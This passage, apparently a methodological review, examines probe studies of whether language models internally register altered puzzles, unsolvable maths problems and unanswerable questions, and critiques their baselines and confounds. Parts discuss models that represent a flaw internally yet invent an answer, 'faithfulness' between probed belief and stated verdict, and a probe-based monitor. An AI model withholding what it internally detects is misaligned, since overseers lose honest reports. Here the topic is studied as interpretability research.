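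In the Active version of one HOB pair, for example, the user wants the car washed before a road trip the next day, and the car wash is five minutes from the user's apartment. In the Removed version, the user is picking up a gift card from the car-wash counter for a friend's birthday. This version removes the constraint, but it also removes the road trip and the apartment and adds a friend, a birthday and a counter.

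### Could wording explain the score?

Testing on unseen scenarios gives some protection against probes that rely on wording. A probe that had learned only that "gift card" means Removed would fail on a scenario about moving a couch. A probe could reach 94.5% from wording alone only if the same wording differences recurred across scenarios.

The rewrites could differ from the originals in length or style. Rewriting a prompt to lift a constraint often means adding an explanation or replacing a demanding errand with a light one. If most rewrites were longer than their originals, or most were shorter, a single cut-off on length would separate many pairs. A language model drafted HOB's texts and may have given the rewrites a recognisable style. The last-token state can reflect anything earlier in the prompt, so a probe could use any of these clues. Nobody has published a measurement of how well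 these clues alone would distinguish rewrites from originals, and the probe study has no text-only baseline (a classifier given the prompt but not the model's internal states).

The layer-by-layer results weakly suggest that probe accuracy reflects wording more in GPT-OSS-20B than in Qwen3-14B. We expect simple features of the wording to be readable in early layers, and the result of an inference about the errand to appear later. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was already 87.5% at layer 4 and reached 88.0% at layer 7, the same score as at layer 20, which the researchers chose as the best. In Qwen3-14B, it rose more slowly, passing 80% after layer 3, reaching 90% at layer 16 and peaking at layer 27. The evidence is weak because early layers can also carry a good deal of meaning, and the two models differ in many other ways.

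Li and colleagues could run a more direct test on data they already have. They saved hidden states for two further versions of each scenario, one that states the constraint outright and one that adds a filler sentence irrelevant to the decision. The constraint applies in both, so the probe should label both as Active if it tracks the constraint. If it tracks length or extra detail instead, it may label the filler version as Removed.

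Repeating the experiment on the human-checked pairs would remove most of the clues from length and style, but a probe might still separate "couch" from "lamp" because one is heavy and the other light. A model could represent the couch's weight without working out that the user can't carry it home. In the terms used for the rabbits, a probe that reads heaviness shows presence, while recognition of consequence requires the model to link the weight to the option of walking. A researcher could check for that link by asking a question about the couch where its weight is irrelevant, such as what colour its cover should be. A probe for heaviness would still respond, but a probe for the constraint should not.

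The 94.5% result shows that the final hidden state carries information that distinguishes HOB's Active prompts from their rewrites. The model may also recognize that the changed detail matters, but the result does not yet show this.

### An earlier probe on Knights and Knaves

Before the car-wash question spread, Xie, Huang and colleagues probed models on Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what the characters say about one another. A program generated the puzzles, along with altered versions in which one changed statement leads to a different solution.

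They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on puzzles and their answers, without any reasoning steps, until it had memorised many of them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. To measure memorisation they multiplied two quantities,

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small alteration. A model that solves 80% of the originals but only half of those once altered scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

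One alteration, much like those made to famous puzzles, swaps the roles so that the prompt defines knights as liars. The fine-tuned models got almost none of these puzzles right, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept assuming that knights tell the truth and ignored the new definition.

Their probe instead tested whether the fine-tuned model distinguished true from false statements about a puzzle. They collected the model's internal outputs for 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements and trained a logistic regression to separate the two sets. Accuracy rose through the layers to a near-perfect peak at about layer 14 or 15. For puzzles with more characters, accuracy passed 85% only at later layers, possibly because these puzzles needed more internal computation.

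These figures are training accuracies, measured on the statements the classifier learned from. Llama3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, ten times the number of statements, so a classifier could score almost perfectly even on random labels. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is more useful evidence. That model scored much lower under the same procedure, which suggests that fine-tuning made true and false statements easier to separate. Without held-out puzzles, though, we can't tell whether the separation would carry over to new ones.

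Xie and colleagues did use held-out data in a second experiment. They took puzzles that the fine-tuned Llama3-8B had solved and tried to predict which ones it would fail after an alteration. On three-character puzzles, a classifier using features of the text, including word counts and length, reached an AUROC of 0.627, and the best classifier using hidden states reached 0.70. The gain is modest, and picking the best layer after seeing the test scores may have inflated it. The hidden states contained some information about how fragile a solution was, but they came from the original puzzles, so they could not show whether the model registered an alteration.

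The role-swapped puzzles would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train a truth probe on ordinary puzzles, check it on held-out ones, and then apply it to puzzles where knights lie. If the probe's scores matched the new definition while the model's answer matched the old one, that would be evidence that the model registered a consequence of the change but did not use it. If the scores also matched the old definition, the mistake would already be present in the model's internal state.

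### Comparing a probe with the text and the output

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes the kind of comparisons that the constraint study lacks. In its experiments, models received a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained a single edit that made them invalid. These logic problems have no famous original, so the results concern probing in general rather than altered puzzles.

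The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time. Someone looking only at its answers would conclude that it could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Other ways of reading the same trials gave different results:

| Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's final answer | 0.500 |
| A separate text-embedding model | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises | 0.759 |
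| The model's own probabilities for YES and NO | 0.887 |
| A probe on its hidden states | 0.964 |

The two text-only scores measure how well a classifier can do without access to the model being studied. Word overlap alone reached 0.759, so a probe score of 0.80 would have been weak even though chance is 0.5. The probe scored considerably higher than that. It also scored 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that use essentially the same words as the valid ones, where counting words doesn't help.

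The researchers tested the probe on whole logical structures left out of its training, and they chose the layer using only the training structures. If a researcher instead tries dozens of layers and reports the one with the highest test score, that score may be partly due to luck. This is a smaller concern for Qwen3-14B in the constraint study, where accuracy stayed above 90% across more than twenty neighbouring layers.

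Comparing a probe with the model's own probabilities can show that the information the probe finds also reached the output. Qwen3-0.6B assigned more probability to YES than to NO in every trial, but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions. So most of the information in the hidden states had reached the output probabilities, even though the final YES or NO answer didn't show it. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the output probabilities was 0.076 in the 0.6B model, but only 0.010 in a 4B model and 0.008 in an 8B model.

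Something similar may be true of the car wash. Qwen3-14B, one of the two models in the probe study, preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question that Li and colleagues tried. At 10 metres, it chose walking for both the coffee shop and the car wash, but with different log-odds: +17.8 for the coffee shop and +11.8 for the car wash. A probe on these prompts could therefore succeed by finding something that the output probabilities already contain, whether the constraint or just the word "car" caused the difference. A claim that the model holds hidden knowledge should rest on what the probe finds beyond those probabilities.

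### Removing parts of the prompt

One way to check what a probe depends on is to delete the information that the model would need to make the judgement. If the probe still succeeds, it must be using something else.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports such a test. With the premises in place, the probe scored 0.962. A probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers deleted the premises, leaving nothing in the prompt to determine whether the conclusion followed, and 0.828 when they used premises from an unrelated problem. Much of the probe's apparent ability to detect validity therefore came from the conclusions alone, presumably because the edited ones sounded less plausible.

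The size of this effect depended on the edit. Without the premises, a probe scored 0.933 on conclusions that the researchers had negated, but only 0.592 on conclusions in which two participants had swapped roles. With the premises present, the score on role swaps rose to 0.915. The role swaps are therefore much better evidence that the model compared the conclusion with the premises, although they contributed only a small part of the overall score.

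For the rabbit problem, the equivalent step is to delete everything that identifies it as Fibonacci's and leave a sentence about an infertile pair. The accuracy of a probe that detects whether the model recognizes the change should then drop to chance, because the remaining text no longer resembles a familiar problem, while a probe that detects only the word "infertile" would be unaffected.

The opposite check removes text that reveals the label. If the Removed prompts often contain a phrase such as "I only need to", a researcher can delete the phrase, or add it to both versions, and test the probe again. A probe that tracks the constraint should keep most of its score. This check matters even more for reasoning models. If a model has written that the rabbits cannot breed, a probe applied to a later token may only be detecting that sentence. To claim that the model registered the infertility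 before mentioning it, the researcher has to apply the probe to an earlier token, or remove the sentence and run the model again.

Simple text features are even harder for a probe to beat when models write full answers. For a 4B model that wrote its own conclusions, the baseline of ten simple text features predicted which were correct with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. Incorrect answers were often fragments, which a reader could spot without looking inside the model.

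### Comparing answers within the same question

A probe can also score well by recognising difficult questions. Suppose a researcher wants to predict template answers and has 50 hard puzzles, on which the model gives the template answer 90% of the time, and 50 easy ones, on which it does so 10% of the time. A detector that recognises only whether a puzzle is hard would have an AUROC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

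The first term covers cases where the template answer comes from a hard puzzle and the correct answer from an easy one. The second covers ties, which count as half. The detector achieves this even though it contains no information about what happened on a particular attempt.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new structures better than any probe on the model's hidden states just before it began its answer.

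The remedy is to compare attempts at the same question. If a model answers one puzzle twenty times and sometimes gives the template answer, a researcher can check whether the detector scores those attempts above the correct ones. A detector that only recognizes hard puzzles would do no better than chance (0.5). The comparison must use a model state from after the answers begin to diverge, because the state at the last token of the prompt is the same on every attempt.

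Researchers can use paired prompts to make a similar comparison before the answer starts, by counting how often the probe scores the Active version of a scenario above the Removed version. Topic and general difficulty then matter much less, since both versions share them. But a systematic difference in wording would still produce a high count, so this method needs minimal pairs too.

### Separating a changed word from a recognised deviation

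None of the studies so far can distinguish a model that represents an altered detail from one that recognises it as a change from a familiar problem. An experiment could do so by making the same change to a familiar problem and to an unfamiliar one.

In the rabbit example, the familiar setting is Fibonacci's problem, with a pair that is either fertile or permanently infertile. For the unfamiliar setting, a researcher would write a new problem of similar length, perhaps about the cost of feeding a pair of rabbits, and again make the pair fertile or infertile. One version of each problem contains the word "infertile", but the word contradicts a version the model has learned only in Fibonacci's problem.

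It would be tempting to train a probe to pick out the infertile Fibonacci prompt from the other three and treat success as proof. That would be a mistake. Suppose the probe adds one point for Fibonacci's problem and one point for the word "infertile":

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci's problem, fertile pair | 1 |
| Fibonacci's problem, infertile pair | 2 |
| New problem, fertile pair | 0 |
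| New problem, infertile pair | 1 |

A cut-off of 1.5 identifies the altered famous problem perfectly, even though neither ingredient marks a conflict between them. The researcher should compare the effect of the change in the two settings:

D = (familiar altered − familiar original) − (new altered − new original).

Each term in D is the probe's score before it is converted into a probability. In the example, D = (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0, as we would expect from presence alone. A signal for deviation should rise more when the change occurs in the familiar problem, making D positive.

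A stronger version uses wording that is normal in one famous puzzle and abnormal in another. In the familiar ants puzzle, each ant chooses its direction at random. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host who knows where the prize is deliberately opens a losing door, and an altered version has him open a door at random. Random choice is therefore expected for the ants but a deviation for the host, and the reverse is true of deliberate choice. No probe that adds one score for the puzzle and another for the wording can label all four cases correctly. The two deviations together contain the same puzzles and wordings as the two familiar versions, so the two pairs would have equal total scores.

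A probe could still learn these particular combinations without finding a general signal. The decisive test is on puzzles absent from its training. A probe trained on the ants and host puzzles should also respond when someone alters the rabbits or twelve coins puzzle. The researcher would need to confirm that the model has memorized the original puzzles, for instance by asking it to complete their text, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. The researcher would also need to test text-only and output-probability baselines on the same unseen puzzles.

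The Knights and Knaves generator lets researchers control directly how familiar a puzzle is to a model. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of between 200 and 10,000 puzzles and kept others for testing. A researcher could compare three groups: puzzles the model has memorised, copies with one statement changed, and new puzzles from the same generator. Since all three use the same templates, wording would do little to distinguish them. A signal for familiarity would be strong for the memorised puzzles, weak for the new ones, and perhaps in between for the altered copies. A signal for deviation should be strongest for the altered copies, because only they resemble a known puzzle but differ from it.

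Deliberately memorising generated puzzles may work differently from gradually learning a famous puzzle from many sources, so a positive result would need to be repeated with real famous puzzles. Researchers would still need a further control, using changes that don't affect the answer, such as the hares, to tell whether the model registers only that a detail has changed or also that the change matters.

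## Probes on problems made unsolvable by a change

Most of the internal evidence on changed problems concerns changes that make the problem unsolvable. Researchers remove a condition from a standard problem, or add one that contradicts the rest, and look for signs of the defect in the model's hidden states. Models often give made-up answers to these problems.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* includes a problem about license plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, "and the two letters must be the same". No plate can meet both conditions on the letters. Llama-3.1-8B multiplied 26 × 1 × 10 × 9 to get 2,340, halved it by mistake and answered 1,170. A probe on its hidden states nevertheless classed the problem as unsolvable.

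The template answer would have been 26 × 25 × 10 × 9 = 58,500. The model instead followed the altered detail and dropped the word "different". So a model that invents an answer to an unsolvable problem is not always returning the familiar answer, although studies of unsolvable problems usually count both as the same failure.

### Questions that a passage does not answer

This line of work began with reading comprehension. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a passage that sometimes did not contain the answer. They took the questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (built from Google searches) and MuSiQue (whose questions require several facts).

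For each model and question set, they collected hidden states on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. They trained a logistic regression on the last-layer state of the first generated token to predict whether the question was answerable. As a baseline, they trained the same classifier on the embedding layer, which holds each token's starting vector before the model adds any context.

They scored the results with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable and R is the share of unanswerable questions that were flagged. The table gives their results for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The last row follows from the sizes of the test sets.

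| Flan-T5 | SQuAD | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, ordinary prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Model's answers, prompt with a hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 40.1 | 23.0 | 47.4 |
| Probe on the last layer, ordinary prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, Flan-T5 declined to answer only a few percent of the unanswerable Natural Questions items, so the probe was not simply detecting an upcoming refusal. The probe scored 86.1 on that set, only 4.5 points more than calling every question unanswerable would score. It beats that baseline by much more on SQuAD and MuSiQue.

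The embedding baseline is a weak control because one token's starting vector contains nothing about the passage or how it relates to the question. Beating it therefore does not rule out superficial cues. For Natural Questions, for instance, the researchers built unanswerable examples by pairing each question with the most similar paragraph not marked as containing the answer, which could leave a recognisable pattern in the wording. Transfer between question sets is better evidence. Classifiers trained on one set scored lower on the others but stayed well above the embedding baseline, and cues found in only one set would not explain that result.

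The second row adds a hint that a question may have no answer. The hint raised the model's own score to about the level of the probe, while the probe's score on SQuAD hardly moved (89.9 without the hint, 89.4 with it). The model could therefore use the information when the prompt gave it a way to do so. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across models and sets.

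Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the states in three dimensions. Unanswerable questions that a model had wrongly answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had correctly declined. When a model wrongly answers, its internal signal that the question is unanswerable may therefore be weaker, in addition to the model failing to act on it.

Later studies kept the basic design. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports 85% to 90% accuracy for linear probes on SQuAD in Gemma 2, a newer model. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) finds candidate directions without training a classifier, by taking the difference between the average states for answerable and unanswerable questions.

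### Solvability and verbalization

The unsolvable problems in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* are closer to edited versions of known problems than passages without an answer are. The paper uses ReliableMath, a set of 313 solvable mathematics problems, from high-school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable variants. Each variant lacks essential information or contains a contradiction.

Seven models wrote out solutions under several prompts. The researchers sampled 20 tokens evenly from each response, saved their hidden states and trained two probes on them:

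- The *solvability probe*, which the paper calls the knowledge probe, predicts whether the problem really has a solution.
- The *verbalization probe* predicts whether the response treats the problem as unsolvable. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplied these labels, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on 100 responses.

About 81% of the solvability probe's training examples came from unsolvable problems. Depending on the model, only 23% to 46% of the verbalization probe's examples came from responses that concluded a problem was unsolvable.

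| Model | Solvability, AUROC | Verbalization, AUROC | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 75° |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 70° |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 62° |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 60° |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 50° |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 52° |
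| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 68° |

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If k is the solvability direction and v the verbalization direction, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = k·v / (|k| |v|).

The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The paper concludes that the models represent solvability separately from the verdict they will express.

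The cosines support a difference but also show considerable overlap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so even 0.255 is far above what chance would produce. Two solvability probes trained on different halves of the problems would not point in exactly the same direction either. Researchers would need to measure the angle between two such probes to judge how much of a 60° gap reflects two distinct properties rather than training noise.

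In all seven models, the two probes' scores on unsolvable problems correlated more strongly when the model abstained (0.47 to 0.75) than when it invented an answer (0.25 to 0.64). Abstentions also differed from invented answers more in their verbalization scores than in their solvability scores, partly because the researchers had trained the verbalization probe to separate those two kinds of response.

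### What a different prompt changes

The researchers then varied how strongly the prompt suggested that a problem might be unsolvable. The "aware" prompt allowed the model to reply that the problem had no solution, and the "biased" prompt added that the problem was highly likely to be unsolvable. With each step, the model abstained more often on unsolvable problems, while its abstention on solvable ones rose much less.

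The paper measured internal changes by counting how often each probe's prediction on unsolvable problems differed from its prediction under the standard prompt. Under the biased prompt, the verbalization prediction alone flipped in 27.1% to 55.2% of cases, depending on the model, and the solvability prediction alone flipped in 8.2% to 13.3%. The paper takes this to mean that prompts change what the models express while their internal understanding stays largely the same.

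Those figures exclude cases where both predictions flipped. With these included, the solvability prediction changed in 15.1% to 30.3% of cases and the verbalization prediction in 39.3% to 64.1%. The solvability prediction still changed less often, but it is less stable than the first comparison suggests.

The training labels also make this result more likely. A problem has the same solvability label under every prompt, so training on pooled prompts trains the solvability probe to ignore differences between them. The verbalization label changes whenever a prompt changes the model's verdict, so the verbalization probe learns to respond to those differences. We would therefore expect the solvability probe to flip less often even if the model did not represent the problem's solvability consistently across prompts. A better test would be to train both probes on standard prompts and apply them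 unchanged to the others.

### How the signal develops during reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tracked reasoning models as they worked through problems. The problems came mainly from SUM, a set of competition-style mathematics problems that its creators made unanswerable, for instance by deleting key information or adding unrealistic conditions. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the model to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

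Even so, most of the models failed on more than half the problems. The table shows results for 284 unanswerable test problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response.

| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
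| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

Liu and colleagues call the last outcome "cognitive fixation". The model keeps returning to the same difficulty, sometimes after writing that information is missing, and runs out of tokens.

The researchers interrupted the failed responses at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the responses that had reached no conclusion, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted. Responses that had invented an answer switched to abstention less often. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and a high share of the explanations were correct. This shows that the models can find the flaw when told that the question has no answer. It would be useful to make the same request about intact problems and see how often the models invent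 a flaw.

The researchers trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions and used 200 pairs to choose a layer. They sampled 1,000 token states from the model's reasoning on each question, using the output of the attention step. The probes' accuracy on the test problems increased steadily as the reasoning progressed and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. Over complete responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 0.936 for Qwen3-14B.

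The rise may come from averaging rather than from the model becoming more certain. At each point, the researchers averaged the probe's output over all tokens so far, which reduces noise. If one token gave an AUROC of 0.70, and scores for the two kinds of problem followed normal curves of equal width, averaging nine independent tokens would raise the AUROC to 0.94 without any change in the underlying signal. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

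*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* measured successive parts of the reasoning separately and found a different pattern. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had the lowest score above, the solvability signal was better than chance from the earliest part of the reasoning, stayed fairly flat, and declined slightly in the final response. The verbalization signal started lower and rose throughout. The two papers used different problems and prompts, but averaging could explain much of the disagreement.

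Liu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence when it answered "I don't know" at an interruption. The model gave this answer less often, and with less confidence, in responses that went on to fail than in those that ended in abstention. As with the reading-comprehension questions, the evidence of a defect appears weaker in the failures. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as one between awareness and action, and they built a monitor on the probe to close it.

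### Whether the label measures knowledge

The probe is trained to predict whether a problem can be solved. The researchers take this label from their own edits to the problem, not from the model, yet titles such as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* make a claim about what the model knows. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), a follow-up by the researchers behind the two-probe study, describes the true label as a "proxy" for the model's belief.

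If a model wrongly believes that a solvable problem is unsolvable, a probe for belief should output "unsolvable", but training on the true label counts that output as an error. The probe therefore learns whatever best predicts the truth, which may be the model's judgement or only information the model could use to make one. In the license-plate problem, the hidden states could contain "different" and "the same" without the model having compared them, and the probe could learn to connect them during training.

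The follow-up translated the ReliableMath problems into French and Greek, and defined *faithfulness* as how often the solvability probe's prediction matched the verdict in the text. For Qwen3-4B on English unsolvable problems, faithfulness was 0.484 under the standard prompt and 0.773 under the aware prompt. If the probe is a proxy for what the model knew, the low rate under the standard prompt could mean that the model knew about half the problems were unsolvable and did not say so. However, the probe itself missed at least 23% of the problems. The model abstained on only about 25%, so even if every mismatch (51.6%) was a problem that the probe flagged and the model answered, the probe flagged at most about 77%. It flagged fewer if some mismatches were problems where the model abstained but the probe predicted a solution existed.

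The license-plate case is also unclear. Its solvability score was +0.72. If that score is the log-odds of "unsolvable", as is usual in logistic regression, it corresponds to a probability of 67%. But 81% of the training examples were unsolvable, so a classifier that didn't use the hidden states would give every problem log-odds of about 1.45. Unless the researchers corrected for this imbalance, the probe gave the license-plate problem a lower probability of being unsolvable than the average training example.

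The meaning of "unsolvable" is also open to dispute. *FLOWEDIT* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several answers, one for each way of removing the conflict. The paper collects the largest subsets of conditions that are consistent and lead to a unique answer. The license-plate problem has two such answers, 58,500 if the letters differ and 2,340 if they match. A model that silently chooses one has still failed to point out the conflict, but it may have represented the problem as having two incompatible readings rather than no solution. A probe with two labels cannot distinguish these two representations.

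To show that a model has worked out that a problem is impossible, researchers need edits that do not make the problem look impossible. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* has a useful design for this, though for a different task. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and a candidate statement gives its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the candidate alone does not show whether it is true, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. With the moves included, a probe scored 0.70 on short paths, where the model could partly follow the ant, and 0.58 on longer ones.

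A comparable test of solvability could use two versions of a problem about the area of a triangle, one with sides 3, 4 and 5 and the other with sides 3, 4 and 8. The second triangle cannot exist, because its two shorter sides add up to less than 8. A box, however, can have either set of numbers as its dimensions. A probe that flagged the impossible triangle but neither box would be much better evidence that the model had combined the conditions.

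### The model's own text may carry the label

Both mathematics studies read hidden states while the model writes, so once it has written "this is impossible", later states can reflect those words. In another example from *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, the task is to divide 10 by 0. The model repeatedly wrote "undefined", and the solvability score was +2.55, much higher than in the license plate example.

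We can estimate how much a giveaway of this kind could contribute. Suppose a share s of the unsolvable examples contains it, and the probe detects nothing else. The probe ranks those examples above every solvable one and guesses on the rest, so

AUROC = s + ½(1 − s) = ½(1 + s).

In the two-probe study, about 81% of the examples came from unsolvable problems, and 23% to 46% came from responses that concluded the problem was unsolvable. If nearly all those conclusions were correct, then s, the share of examples from unsolvable problems whose response said so, is between about 0.28 and 0.57. A probe that detected only this written verdict could then reach an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.78, compared with the reported 0.655 to 0.872. These are upper estimates, because many of the sampled tokens come before the verdict.

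The prompts may have given the probes a second clue that a problem was unsolvable. For unsolvable problems only, the researchers also used a "conditioned" prompt, which stated whether the likely flaw was a contradiction or missing information. They pooled the prompts when training the probes. Of the problems, 78% are unsolvable, compared with 81% of the training examples, which is close to what we would expect if the conditioned responses were included. Those responses would make up a fifth to a quarter of the unsolvable examples, so a probe that detected only this prompt would score between 0.60 and 0.625. That would account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's advantage over chance, but the Qwen models scored well above that range. *More Capable, Less Faithful* avoids this problem by pooling only the standard and aware prompts, and it still reports a signal for solvability in all the models it tested.

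The most useful comparison would be between solvable problems and the unsolvable ones that the model answered anyway. The probe could not rely on a written refusal in those cases, which are the ones where a hidden signal would matter. The overall AUROCs combine them with unsolvable problems that the model correctly declined to answer. The 2023 experiment is stronger on this point because Flan-T5 almost never declined a Natural Questions or MuSiQue item under the ordinary prompt.

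Another option is to read the states before the model writes anything. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat the states of all the prompt's tokens as a cloud of points and summarise its shape in seven numbers. Across eight models, a classifier using those numbers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for the strongest alternative. Ambiguity differs from a contradiction in a mathematics problem, but reading the states this early would also suit edited problems. The two-probe study came closest to this timing with the first part of DeepSeek's working, where the solvability signal was already above chance. Its highest solvability score, 0.872 for Qwen3-4B Thinking, came from the final response, after the model had written out all its reasoning.

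Probes that read hidden states early in the working still need a text baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt and the first 48 tokens of working to predict whether the answer will be correct. Hidden states beat a word-frequency classifier on the same text by 0.118 AUROC, but the paper concludes that hidden states do not beat every method of reading the visible text.

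### Variants of one problem in training and test

The 1,102 unsolvable variants come from 313 originals, an average of 3.5 per original. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* tested its probes on "held-out problems" but does not specify whether it kept each original and its variants on the same side of the split. If it held out individual versions, the probe could have trained on one edit of the license-plate problem and been tested on another.

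Such an overlap could raise or lower the score. Two variants that lack the same condition are near-copies with the same label, which would inflate the score. But an original in the test set would have only unsolvable relatives in training, so a probe that recognised the problem would tend to misclassify it. The test set is also small, with about 20,000 token states. That is roughly a sixth of the data, which implies only about 50 solvable problems. In the follow-up, a probe trained on all the languages together did at least as well as separate probes, but some of that advantage could come from repeated problems if a French version was in training and its English counterpart in the test set.

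Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They trained probes on SUM and tested them on UMWP, a set of edited word problems from other, mostly elementary sources. AUROC on UMWP ranged from 0.871 to 0.970 across five models, and for four of them it was at least as high as on SUM. Memorised problems are unlikely to explain these results.

Differences in the responses might still transfer. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished three types of reasoning task with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Probes in the solvability studies could also be relying on length. R1-Distill-Llama-8B used an average of 5,088 tokens on unanswerable SUM problems and 3,446 on answerable ones. But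 Qwen3-14B used almost the same number on both (3,713 and 3,768) and had the highest probe score on SUM, so average length cannot explain its result.

### Altered problems that still have an answer

The solvability probes generalise to new mathematics problems, at least in the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested. The probes could be detecting any of several signals. The table shows how three candidate signals should respond to versions of the rabbit problem.

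| Prompt | Signal that no answer exists | Signal of departure from a familiar text | Signal that the working is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci's original | Low | Low | Low |
| Hares in place of rabbits | Low | High | Low |
| Permanently infertile pair | Low | High | Probably low |
| Breeding rate deleted | High | High | High |

The studies of unsolvable problems apply directly to the last prompt, and a solvability probe might support a request for the missing rate. However, their AUROCs combine problems with a removed condition and problems with a contradictory one, so a good score does not show that the probe works equally well when no word marks the change.

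The infertile-pair problem has an answer, so a signal that no answer exists should stay low on it. A signal that the text departs from a familiar version would be more useful, but the solvability studies cannot separate it from a signal of unsolvability, because every edited problem in them is also unsolvable. The original problems come from public sources, including AIME, and the models may have memorised only some of them.

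The separation between solvability and verbalization may not carry over either. When a problem is unsolvable, the model can report what it has detected in one word, such as "unsolvable", and a prompt can invite it to do so. The infertile pair has no equivalent word. To use the detail, the model has to replace one calculation with another, and a direction that makes it more likely to abstain would push it away from the right answer. *Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, 2025) raises a related doubt even for solvability, reporting that steering along the belief direction left final solutions unchanged.

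To help settle which signal existing probes detect, a researcher could train one on originals and unsolvable variants, then apply it without further training to altered problems that still have answers. If the probe classed the problems about the infertile pair and the hares as unsolvable, along with the one whose rate was deleted, it would be responding to unfamiliar wording. If it flagged only the problem with the deleted rate, it would be a better detector of missing answers, but it would not warn that a model was about to give the growth series for rabbits that cannot breed.

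## Surprisal at the changed word

Much of the doubt about probes concerns what they learn from the labelled examples they are trained on. Measuring surprisal requires no extra training, because a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next word. A researcher can run an altered problem through the model and see how probable the altered detail was.

### What the number measures

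The surprisal of a word w after a text c is

S(w | c) = −log₂ p(w | c),

where p(w | c) is the probability the model gave to w after reading c. The unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 carries 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. A word that was certain to come next carries none.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example that "Paris" should have a lower surprisal than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is". The paper adds that this might show only that "Paris" ends such sentences more often in the training data. Likewise, if "infertile" has a high surprisal in Fibonacci's problem, the model may have learned the problem's usual wording without learning why fertility matters.

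A word's surprisal is calculated from probabilities the model assigns before reading the word. The hidden state at the previous token determines these probabilities, so they are the same whether the next word is "fertile" or "infertile". High surprisal therefore shows that the model gave the word a low probability, but not that any later state recorded a mismatch.

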